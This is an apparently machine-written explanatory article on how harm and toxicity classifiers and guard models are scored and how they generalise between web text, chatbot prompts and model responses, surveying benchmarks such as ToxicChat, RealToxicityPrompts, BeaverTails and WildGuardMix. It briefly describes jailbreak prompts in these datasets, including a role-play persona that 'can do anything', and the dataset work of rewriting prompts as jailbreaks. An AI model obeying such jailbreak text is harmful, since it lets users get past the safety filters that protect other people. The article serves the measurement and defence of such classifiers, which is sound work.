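# How toxicity and harm classifiers generalise between user prompts, model responses and web text

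## What does a harm classifier judge, and how is it scored?

A harm classifier, also called a detector, is a program that takes a text and scores how toxic or harmful it is. Publishers and online platforms adopted these programs to find abusive comments among many ordinary ones. Companies that run chatbots now also use them to check what users type and what the language model writes back. Researchers use them for measurement, for example to count how often an attack gets a harmful answer out of a model.

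A harm classifier takes a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and any text that scores above it is flagged. The operator also decides what happens next, such as a block, a human review or a standard refusal. A written policy defines what counts as harm, and the classifier learned from examples that someone labelled according to that policy. Most policies are lists of categories, and many classifiers score each category separately. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) uses the highest category score as the overall score. A comment that scores 0.05 for hate, 0.12 for violence and 0.71 for harassment therefore scores 0.71 overall and is flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

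### Web text, prompts and responses

Web text is what people write online for other people, such as comments, posts and articles. In the web comment "Learn to park, you absolute muppet", the rudeness is in the words.

A prompt is a message that a user sends to a chatbot. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) gives a mild example in which a user asks how to put sand down someone's pants. The wording is inoffensive, so any harm lies in what the user wants help doing.

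A response is the model's reply. In the same example, the model gives numbered steps (come up from behind, pour quickly, act normal afterwards), then adds a note that such behaviour is disrespectful and that kindness is better. Padhi and colleagues count the reply as harmful despite this note, though a program that had learned to look for insults would find none in it.

A prompt classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability that a prompt x has the label y, which is either safe or unsafe. A response classifier estimates p(y | x, r), where y is the label of the response r and the prompt x is context.

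Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. Policies for the two tasks also differ in wording. Under the instructions in *ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, 2024), a prompt breaks the rule against hate speech if it contains or asks for hateful content, whereas a response breaks it only if the chatbot produces such content.

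Web text doesn't fit well into a harm classifier's prompt or response slot, because it is neither a user's message to a chatbot nor a chatbot's reply. When the ShieldGemma Team tested their classifier on passages from a web crawl, they entered the passages as responses to an empty prompt.

Most recent classifiers are guard models, that is, harm classifiers built from a language model to check a chatbot's prompts, responses or both. A guard model receives the policy, the conversation and an instruction to assess one side of it, and it writes a one-word verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The score comes from the step before the word appears. A language model assigns every candidate word a number, called a logit, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the two logits that matter into a probability:

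p(unsafe | x, r) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a is the logit of "unsafe" and b is the logit of "safe". For prompt classification, r is empty. With a = 2.0 and b = 0.5, the result is about 0.82. This score has the form of a probability, but it is calibrated only if 82% of the texts that score 0.82 are unsafe.

### The systems that recur

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective API with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. The classifier has an older design and accepts any text, with no separate setting for prompts or responses. It scores online comments for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat, and for years researchers also ran it on text from language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

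*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the OpenAI moderation endpoint, a standalone classifier trained partly on OpenAI's own traffic to predict eight categories of sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing content. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the endpoint as covering both prompts and responses, and Inan and colleagues complained that it does not tell the two apart. In the version they examined, it accepted either kind of text but performed the same task on both.

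Six guard models come up repeatedly, and all six judge both prompts and responses.

Inan and colleagues built the first version of Meta's Llama Guard from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of which they held back for testing. Meta built the second and third versions on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields. *Safety Reconstructed*, by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), includes a fourth version, with 12 billion parameters, in its comparison.

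WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners, adds a third verdict on whether the response refuses the request. Rao and colleagues wanted this because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them.

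Google built ShieldGemma on its Gemma 2 models, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It outputs yes or no for one kind of harm at a time, and the ShieldGemma Team use the highest score across all kinds as the overall score.

Granite Guardian is IBM's family of harm classifiers. Besides general harm, the 2024 models look for attempts to trick the chatbot into misbehaving (only in prompts) and for claims that a source document does not support (only in responses). In its documentation, IBM calls checking user text and checking model text "fundamentally different use cases". The family has since reached version 4.1, described in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*.

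NemoGuard is a content safety model that NVIDIA adapted from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and later renamed Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier with an unusual set of three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" is for texts that are safe under some reasonable policies and unsafe under others. These texts count as unsafe in the classifier's strict mode and as safe in its loose mode. A companion version checks a response word by word as the chatbot writes it.

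### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful under its policy, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 80 / 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 80 / 100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean,

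F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier cannot buy a good F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the single most blatant text.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would be 94% in this example, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked their annotators' work. Undesired texts were so rare that overall agreement between annotators and auditors could be very high even if they disagreed about those texts, so the team switched to F1 on a sample chosen to include likely violations.

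All of these numbers are for a single threshold. At a higher threshold, the same classifier might flag only 60 prompts, 54 of them harmful, which raises precision to 0.90 but lowers recall to 0.54 and F1 to 0.68. At a lower threshold, it might flag 200 prompts, 95 of them harmful, for a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.63. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, and the AUPRC is the area under that curve. It equals 1 if every harmful text scores above every harmless one. Random scores would give an AUPRC of roughly the share of harmful texts in the set, here 0.10. AUPRC measures how well the scores rank texts, not whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold.

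Papers report different metrics. Inan and colleagues used AUPRC, partly because it helps an operator who has yet to choose a threshold, but they could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service, neither of which gave them a probability. Lek and colleagues report both AUPRC and F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, because operators often do not know how common harm will be in their traffic and so cannot tune the threshold to it. *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal F1", which is F1 at the threshold that maximises it on the test set. A classifier's optimal F1 is never lower than its F1 at 0.5 and is sometimes much higher, so the two kinds of F1 should not be mixed in one ranking.

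### Three ways in which datasets differ

A classifier learns from one dataset and is then used on others. Statisticians describe a labelled dataset by the joint probability of texts and labels, p(x, y). Here x is any text the classifier takes as input, and p is the true distribution of the data, not the classifier's estimate. The joint probability can be written as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and the common kinds of distribution shift correspond to changes in one of these factors.

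**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of texts, p(x), while the rule for labelling them stays the same. Markov and colleagues encountered it at OpenAI. Public datasets consisted mostly of short passages, many from Wikipedia and Twitter, whereas the company's own traffic was much longer and often included worked examples before the actual request. A threat in the middle of a long prompt is still a threat, but a classifier trained only on short comments has seen no examples of one there. Models trained directly on the public data did poorly on the company's traffic.

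**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), so that the same text gets a different label. Padhi and colleagues give an example of a prompt that is harmful under profanity, in which a user complains of an idiotic neighbour and asks for some swearwords to insult him with. The original Llama Guard policy has six categories (violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning), and ordinary swearing at a neighbour falls under none of them. No classifier can therefore give this prompt a single label that is correct under both policies.

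**Prior shift** is a change in the share of texts that are harmful, called the base rate or p(y), without a change in what harmful texts look like. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. In the collection behind the first Llama Guard, 89 of the 13,997 prompts (0.64%) fall under suicide and self-harm, about sixteen times that share, and 48% of all the prompts are unsafe. Differing definitions may explain part of the contrast, but in most real traffic far less than half of the texts are harmful. When harm is rarer, false positives make up a larger share of a classifier's flags, so its precision drops even though the classifier has not changed.

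In practice, the shifts tend to occur together. The first Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 on the prompts in its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot users. The texts were different, ToxicChat's annotators used a different definition of harm, and harmful prompts are much rarer in ToxicChat. Even random scores earn a higher AUPRC where harm is more common, so some of the drop would have appeared even if Llama Guard had classified both sets equally well. The two figures aren't enough to tell how much of the drop this explains.

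## What is in ToxicChat, RealToxicityPrompts and the other common test sets?

Interpreting a drop like Llama Guard's requires knowing where the texts in each test set came from, who labelled them and under what policy. Despite its name, RealToxicityPrompts contains no requests to a chatbot. The OpenAI Moderation set consists of samples from public data, although Inan and colleagues and Rao and colleagues both describe it as prompts. Most of these sets date from 2020 to 2024, but researchers still rely on them. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 84% of their benchmark's 32,460 texts from ToxicChat, the OpenAI Moderation set, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0.

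### Web text: RealToxicityPrompts and the OpenAI Moderation set

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts* to measure how readily the language models of the time produced toxic text. Models such as GPT-2 continued whatever text they received, rather than replying to it as a chatbot would, so a "prompt" was the opening of a text. The team took a large number of openings, some toxic and some not, from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data that holds about 8 million English documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

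RealToxicityPrompts split OpenWebText's documents into sentences, discarded those shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest with Perspective API. Toxic text is fairly rare online (Perspective gave only 2.1% of OpenWebText's documents a score of 0.5 or more), so a random sample would have contained little of it. The paper therefore sampled 25,000 sentences from each of four equal-width bands of the toxicity score, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1. After removing non-English text, it split each sentence in half by word count into a "prompt" and a "continuation", and scored each half separately with Perspective.

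By design, half of the 100,000 whole sentences had a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.5. Only 21,744 (22%) of the 99,016 prompts in the final set, which are the first halves of these sentences, scored that high. The share fell because the toxic part of a sentence is usually in only one half, and the scores of the two halves are even slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.08). At least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts therefore come from sentences that Perspective scored as toxic.

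The average prompt in RealToxicityPrompts is about 12 tokens long (a token is a word or a punctuation mark), and many break off mid-phrase, as in the made-up example "The mayor told reporters that the whole council was full of". Gehman and colleagues found that some of the prompts that led every model they tested to write something highly toxic end this way or on an opening quotation mark. Prompt classifiers are meant to judge what a user wants, but these fragments aren't requests from users.

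RealToxicityPrompts has no human labels. A prompt counts as toxic if Perspective scores it at 0.5 or higher. By Perspective's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, lack of respect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgement only on small samples. A classifier's result on the set therefore measures how closely it agrees with Perspective, and Perspective itself would get a perfect score. If a newer classifier flags a politely worded slander that Perspective missed, that counts as a false positive. Once Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to extend the set with new text scored by the same service.

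Researchers use RealToxicityPrompts in two ways. Some train or test a classifier on the prompts, which are web text, with the scores as labels. Gehman and colleagues used the prompts only to elicit text from models. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt from each model and recorded whether Perspective scored any of them as toxic. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. In the second use, the classifier scores model output, so a result reported "on RealToxicityPrompts" may be about either web text or model output.

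The OpenAI Moderation set is smaller, with 1,680 human-labelled texts. OpenAI released it in August 2022 alongside a faster version of its moderation endpoint (*New and improved content moderation tooling*, 2022). Markov and colleagues also tested their classifier on OpenAI's own traffic, but they could not share those texts for privacy and legal reasons. The released set contains only what they call "text samples" from public data. The public data they used for training came from academic datasets and Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. Because none of the released texts came from OpenAI's users, they are better described as web text than as prompts, and a high score on this set is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise a harmful request.

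The labels follow the endpoint's eight categories, three of which are severe subcategories for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. The policy makes some allowances for context, accepting sex education and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. "I will kill you" counts as violence, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it might be unobjectionable in a novel. No category covers crime or dangerous advice, so a polite request for help with tax fraud would be labelled harmless. Rao and colleagues count 522 of the 1,680 texts (31%) as harmful. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 3.4% of texts were harmful.

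### Prompts from real users: ToxicChat

Earlier toxicity benchmarks came mostly from social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) suspected in *ToxicChat* that classifiers would overlook harm in that form. One of their examples is a friendly request to rank races by IQ, which ends with a thank-you.

ToxicChat's data came from the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Lin and colleagues randomly sampled conversations from March 30 to April 12, 2023 and kept only the first message and its reply. They removed non-English messages and those of fewer than three words, and masked personal details such as phone numbers.

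Four of the ToxicChat researchers labelled the messages. They took their definition of toxicity from a 2019 competition on offensive language in social media, so they applied a policy from web text to chatbot messages. In a trial on 720 messages, the annotators agreed 96% of the time. They also found messages that try to trick the chatbot into misbehaving, for example by telling it to play a character called DUDE who can do anything. The wording of these messages can be harmless, but the team counted them as toxic and gave them a second label, "jailbreaking".

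Most messages were harmless, so the team wanted to avoid reading all of them. No threshold on Perspective's score separated toxic from harmless messages well, but messages with very low scores were nearly always harmless. The team therefore treated any message scoring below 10^−1.43 (about 0.037) as non-toxic without reading it. In the first stage, 4,668 of 7,599 messages fell below this cut-off, and people labelled the other 2,931. In the second stage, people labelled all 2,756 additional messages. According to Lin and colleagues' post introducing the dataset, 10,166 messages remained after the team removed texts unsuitable for release, and 5,634 of these have human labels.

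Two annotators read each message sent for human review, and the group discussed every disagreement. GPT-4 then checked the messages marked harmless for toxic ones the annotators had missed.

In the trial, the filter would have missed 1 of 48 toxic messages, which Lin and colleagues judged acceptable. With only 48 cases, however, the true share of misses could be as high as about 11% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The misses are also unlikely to be random, because a program trained on online comments is most likely to give a very low score to a harmful request in polite language, and such requests are what set chatbot prompts apart. The labels of the 4,532 messages that nobody read are therefore less trustworthy than the rest, but Lin and colleagues used only the human-labelled messages to test classifiers.

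In the whole dataset, 7.10% of messages are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaking attempts, or roughly 720 and 180 messages. (The post gives 7.18% and 1.78%.) The human-labelled part has a higher base rate because the filter kept out thousands of messages, which count as harmless by definition. Lin and colleagues randomly split the data into a training half and a test half. In the human-labelled part of the test half, Rao and colleagues count 362 harmful messages out of 2,853, or 12.7%. Testing on the entire test half adds about 2,200 messages, all labelled "non-toxic", which can lower precision but don't affect recall. Two papers can therefore correctly report different F1 scores for the same classifier on "ToxicChat".

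The dataset also includes Vicuna's replies, but the toxicity label applies to the user's message. A request for a racist joke is labelled toxic even if Vicuna declined to tell one. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audited the labels, notes that some replies are empty or missing. ToxicChat can therefore test prompt classification but not response classification.

The messages in ToxicChat come from people who tried out a research demo during two weeks in spring 2023, and more than 99% of the conversations are in English. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that traffic from ChatGPT or Bard would have represented the public better, but the companies did not share it. ToxicChat is still the closest to an ordinary stream of messages among the sets that researchers commonly use to test prompt classifiers, because the team sampled it at random instead of searching for harm.

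### Responses: BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and XSTest-Response

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from "red-team" questions, which people write to provoke a model into a harmful answer. Most test sets for responses begin like this, since answers to everyday questions are seldom harmful. Most of the questions came from a collection that Anthropic had published, and they average 14 words. Ji and colleagues gave them to Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, and set it to vary its wording a great deal so that they got several different answers to each question. The answers average 61 words, far fewer than chatbots now tend to write.

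More than 70 crowdworkers then judged each question together with its answer against 14 categories of harm. These include violence, drugs and terrorism, but also controversial political topics, animal abuse and "non-violent unethical behavior". A pair is safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14 categories, meaning that the exchange as a whole neither causes nor encourages harm. A question about how to make methamphetamine can therefore be part of a safe pair if the answer steers the user away from the idea, while precise instructions would make the pair clearly unsafe. Ji and colleagues chose this rule because systems that score each message separately tend to turn away users whose questions could have had good answers.

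BeaverTails has two versions. The larger has 333,963 labels but only 99,734 different question-answer pairs, since each pair received 3.34 labels on average. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", and crowdworkers agreed with one another 82% of the time. In the smaller version, a single crowdworker judged each of the 30,207 pairs.

SafeRLHF, a sibling project of BeaverTails, shares its questions but has two answers to each, which people compared. Rao and colleagues turned it into a test for classifiers by selecting 1,000 questions that had one safe answer and one unsafe answer. It is an unusually clean test of response classification because every question appears once with each label, so a classifier that used only the question would do no better than chance.

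XSTest is designed to catch chatbots that refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word, such as "killing" in a question about killing a Python process. Its harmless prompts include figures of speech, words with two meanings, historical events and questions about the private data of fictional characters. XSTest contains only prompts. To create XSTest-Response, Rao and colleagues had a range of language models answer them and collected human labels for a sample of the answers. It has 446 answers with a harm label, 78 of them harmful, and 449 with a refusal label, 178 of them refusals. The main text of their paper swaps the harmful and harmless counts, giving 368 harmful answers, but a table in the appendix has the counts used here. Only the appendix counts fit the number of refusals, since a refusal is hardly ever harmful.

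### Sets with both: WildGuardMix and Aegis

Rao and colleagues built WildGuardMix to train and test their classifier. The training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. Most of the prompts are synthetic. The team listed specific topics under 13 kinds of harm, such as body shaming under social stereotypes, and asked GPT-4 to write realistic requests about each. They also had it write harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a request for Captain Ahab's social security number. A second program then rewrote many of the prompts, harmful and harmless alike, as jailbreaks, using two to seven tricks it found in real conversations.

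To collect responses, the team sent each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse. This produced both types of answer to the same prompt, but they are not what the models would have written without the instruction. GPT-4 checked the labels for the training data. On a sample of 500 items, it agreed with human annotators on 92% of the prompt labels, 95% of the refusal labels and only 82% of the response labels.

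Real users wrote very little of this material. The training part includes 1,888 prompts from public chat logs, about 2% of the total, with labels from OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The test part has 1,725 prompts, all synthetic, each paired with a response. Three crowdworkers labelled each pair for harm in the prompt, harm in the response and refusal. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for refusals but only 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses. The majority vote set each label, and the researchers reviewed by hand the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with it.

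The test part shows how far the base rate can vary even within one dataset. About 46% of the prompts are harmful but only 17% of the responses, partly because so many of the responses are refusals. (The counts behind these percentages add up to slightly more than 1,725, a discrepancy that Rao and colleagues leave unexplained.)

Aegis exists in two versions, and papers sometimes use the name for either. Annotators labelled the first version under 13 categories, plus "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases. Users of the set have to decide whether those cases count as harmful, and NVIDIA trained two classifiers on the data, one that counts them as harmful and one that doesn't. The prompts came from Anthropic and the responses from the open model Mistral-7B. Rao and colleagues could use only the prompts, because their release did not separate the turns of a conversation. This gave them 359 prompts,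 65% of them harmful. Aegis 2.0, released in 2025, is far larger. Mo and colleagues took 9,219 samples from it, more than from any other source in their benchmark. A score on "Aegis" in a 2024 paper therefore can't be compared with a score on Aegis 2.0.

BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, the first Aegis and part of WildGuardMix all draw on prompts that Anthropic published, as did the training data of the first Llama Guard. A classifier may therefore have been trained on a test set's prompts, or close variants of them, from a dataset with a different name. Such overlap would weaken any claim that the test set is a held-out source.

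### How the base rate affects the scores

F1 punishes a classifier for flagging everything, but only where harm is rare. If a share b of the texts is harmful, a program that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of b, and therefore

F1 = 2b / (1 + b).

Flagging every example as harmful gives an F1 of 0.23 on the human-labelled test part of ToxicChat, 0.47 on the OpenAI Moderation set and 0.79 on the first Aegis set. An F1 of 0.75 would be a strong result on ToxicChat, but on Aegis it is worse than flagging everything.

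Some test sets contain only harmful prompts. SimpleSafetyTests has 100, written by hand on subjects such as suicide, scams and child abuse. Another example is the set of 239 prompts that Rao and colleagues took from HarmBench, a collection for testing how well chatbots resist jailbreaks. A classifier can't produce false positives on these sets, so one that flags everything gets a perfect F1 of 1, and one that misses a third of the harmful prompts still gets 0.80. The two sets make up two-fifths of the average that Rao and colleagues use to compare prompt classifiers on public benchmarks, so that average favours classifiers that flag more prompts.

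The table describes the version of each set for which counts are available. For SafeRLHF, Aegis and the human-labelled part of ToxicChat, this is the selection Rao and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Unit judged | Source of the texts | Labeller | Policy | Size | Harmful | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | First half of a sentence | OpenWebText | Perspective API | Rude or disrespectful comments | 99,016 | 22% | 2020 |
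| OpenAI Moderation | Passage | Public data | OpenAI's annotators | 8 categories | 1,680 | 31% | 2022 |
| ToxicChat, all | User's message | Vicuna demo | 4 researchers; Perspective for low scorers | Offensive language, plus jailbreaking | 10,166 | 7.1% | 2023 |
| ToxicChat, human-labelled test part | User's message | Vicuna demo | 4 researchers | As above | 2,853 | 12.7% | 2023 |
| BeaverTails, larger version | Question and answer as a whole | Red-team questions, Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers | 14 categories | 99,734 pairs | 55% of labels | 2023 |
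| SafeRLHF | Response | BeaverTails questions, two answers each | Human annotators | Safe or unsafe | 2,000 | 50% | 2023 |
| Aegis, first version | Prompt | Anthropic's prompts | Human annotators | 13 categories, plus "Needs Caution" | 359 | 65% | 2024 |
| WildGuardMix, test part | Prompt | Mostly GPT-4 | 3 crowdworkers per item | 13 categories | about 1,725 | 46% | 2024 |
| WildGuardMix, test part | Response | Several language models | 3 crowdworkers per item | 13 categories | about 1,725 | 17% | 2024 |
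| XSTest-Response | Response | XSTest prompts, several language models | Crowdworkers | As for WildGuardMix | 446 | 17% | 2024 |

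## How well do classifiers trained on web text recognise toxic chatbot prompts?

Before ChatGPT, studies had already shown that classifiers for online abuse often fail on new data, even when they move only from one collection of tweets to another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed studies that trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on others. It reports losses in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two neural networks, one of which had recently beaten earlier models on six datasets, lost more than 30 points on unfamiliar Twitter data. Classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a 2018 language model, lost between 2 and 30 points in tests on four datasets.

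Some of the original scores were too high. In a popular dataset of racist and sexist tweets, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and their tweets appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could score well by learning how those two people write. "Football" and "announcer" were also among the words most strongly associated with hate in that dataset, because the search terms had brought in many tweets about women in sport. Classifiers trained on datasets with more openly abusive texts and less skewed sampling transferred better. Within one group of three datasets, classifiers kept an F1 above 70 on one another's data, compared with about 60 or less outside the group.

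### What a classifier learns from Wikipedia comments

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, examined why classifiers perform worse on datasets they weren't trained on. They fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled toxic or normal, and tested it on tweets. It correctly classified 94% of the tweets that annotators had called abusive and 96% of the harmless ones, but only 62% of the hateful tweets, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. The macro F1 was still 0.90 because the abusive class made up 72% of the offensive tweets in the test set, so that score alone would not reveal how poorly the classifier detected sexist tweets.

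The topics of the Wikipedia comments were part of the problem. A topic model, which groups texts by words that tend to occur together, assigned 54% of the comments to Wikipedia's own business, such as editing, deleting and citing articles. The comments included little racist or sexist abuse. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed the harmless comments about Wikipedia's business from the training data, the classifier improved on every class of tweet. For example, the share of racist tweets it recognised rose from 35% to 40%, and the share of sexist tweets from 26% to 30%. These gains are small, so the excess of comments about Wikipedia's business explains only part of the problem.

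In tests on tweets, tripling the training data from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with equal numbers of toxic and normal ones, made no difference. Raising the proportion of normal comments made the classifier flag fewer tweets, both toxic and harmless. Classifiers trained only on comments about running Wikipedia flagged many harmless tweets, apparently because they had learned to treat anything unlike an editing discussion as toxic. They may therefore also flag harmless chatbot prompts, such as requests for code or homework help.

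### Existing tools on ToxicChat

In 2023, Lin and colleagues tested four existing tools, including the research models ToxDectRoberta and HateBERT, on ToxicChat's user messages. They used the thresholds that the providers recommended, to avoid tuning the tools to their data. The last column shows the share of jailbreaking messages that each tool flagged.

| Tool | Main training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks flagged |
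|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endpoint | Public data and OpenAI's traffic | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| Perspective API | Online comments | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| ToxDectRoberta | Tweets | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | Posts from banned Reddit communities | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |

Perspective and the OpenAI endpoint were usually right when they flagged a message, but they flagged very few. The test half of ToxicChat has about 360 toxic messages, so Perspective's figures imply that it flagged roughly ten of them and one harmless message. The 1.2% of jailbreaks it caught is one message.

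HateBERT failed in the opposite direction, by flagging too many harmless messages. Its reported recall of 77.3% and precision of 6.3% would require about 4,400 flags. Lin and colleagues say they evaluated on the human-labelled messages, but the test half contains only 2,853 of these. The scores do fit the whole test half of about 5,100 messages, but in that case HateBERT flagged about 88% of the harmless messages and only 77% of the toxic ones, which is worse than guessing. This may be due to a fault in the set-up, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on Reddit posts.

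Much of the other tools' low recall comes from their thresholds. In Lin and colleagues' trial, prompts with higher scores from Perspective or OpenAI were generally more likely to be toxic. LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna demo, later published a result for the OpenAI endpoint with the threshold lowered to 0.02. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports recall of 69.9% and precision of 54.8%, for an F1 of 61.4, up from 20.6 at the recommended setting. The lower threshold may not explain the whole improvement, since OpenAI had updated the endpoint in the meantime and LMSYS used a revised version of ToxicChat. Even so, the earlier F1 is poor evidence that the endpoint could not tell toxic prompts from harmless ones. The endpoint is also not a pure case of transfer from web text, because OpenAI trained it partly on its own users' messages.

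The tools also seem to miss many toxic messages in other chat logs. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, compares the OpenAI endpoint with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on online comments. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages at a low threshold of 0.1, and the endpoint flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Manual checks found that most of the messages flagged by only one tool were toxic. If every flag were correct, the endpoint would have caught at most 58% of the toxic messages and Detoxify at most 78%, and any toxic messages that both tools missed would lower these figures. *ShareChat* (2025) still uses the same two tools, with the same threshold for Detoxify, and reports that they flagged 4.1% and 2.8% of the same user messages to ChatGPT.

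### One model, eight sets of training data

The four tools differ in design, training data and threshold, so we can't tell from their results which difference matters. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that varied only the training data. They trained separate copies of RoBERTa-base, a small successor to BERT, on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on the training half of ToxicChat. They then tested every copy on ToxicChat. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds. The table gives the averages, with the standard deviation of F1 in brackets.

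| Training data | Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 |
| HSTA | Tweets | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 (2.5) | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 (4.3) | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | Statements written by GPT-3 | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 (1.8) | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Half-sentences from the web | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 (1.4) | 37.7 |
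| ConvAbuse | Messages to older chatbots | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 (8.0) | 32.3 |
| All six combined | | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 (0.9) | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | Messages to Vicuna | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 (1.2) | 83.5 |

Training on any outside dataset gave much worse results than training on ToxicChat itself. Jigsaw's comments, the standard training material for toxicity classifiers, gave an F1 of 28.4. This is the study's clearest evidence that the data matter, because the same small model, trained in the same way, learned to recognise most toxic prompts once it had seen examples of them.

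Recall alone would make RealToxicityPrompts look like an excellent substitute for ToxicChat as training data. The model trained on RealToxicityPrompts detected 67.5% of the toxic messages and the one trained on ToxicChat detected 68.7%, a difference of four or five messages in a test set with about 360 toxic ones. However, the first model also flagged about 420 harmless messages, compared with about 80 for the second.

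The recall of 67.5% is also surprising because the only toxicity labels in RealToxicityPrompts are Perspective's scores, and Perspective itself caught just 2.7% of the toxic messages. A small model can hardly have learned from those scores to detect harm that Perspective misses. It probably flagged messages much more readily. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues ran Perspective with a cut-off of 0.7, whereas the usual cut-off for toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts is 0.5. Another may be that the model was trained only on fragments of about a dozen words, which gave it little basis for judging a whole instruction.

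ConvAbuse gave the best F1 of the outside datasets, though its results varied so much from run to run that its lead over RealToxicityPrompts is uncertain. It consists of what people typed or said to chatbots, although Lin and colleagues describe it as toxic output from chatbots. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) collected 6,837 user messages for *ConvAbuse* from conversations with a voice assistant, a bot that sold carbon offsets and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. They found that 92% of the abuse was aimed at the system itself. About 40% of the abuse was sexual harassment and 19% was sexism, a very different mixture from the abuse on Twitter.

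ConvAbuse is the only one of the six older datasets in which people address a machine, which may be why it did comparatively well. Its subject matter may also have helped. In WildChat, the OpenAI endpoint classified 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual, and if Vicuna's users had similar interests, training on sexual harassment of chatbots would have helped a model recognise their toxic prompts. Lin and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. People also treated the older systems differently, mostly insulting or propositioning them, because a version of ELIZA can't write an essay or a story on request.

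### Why pooling the datasets did not help

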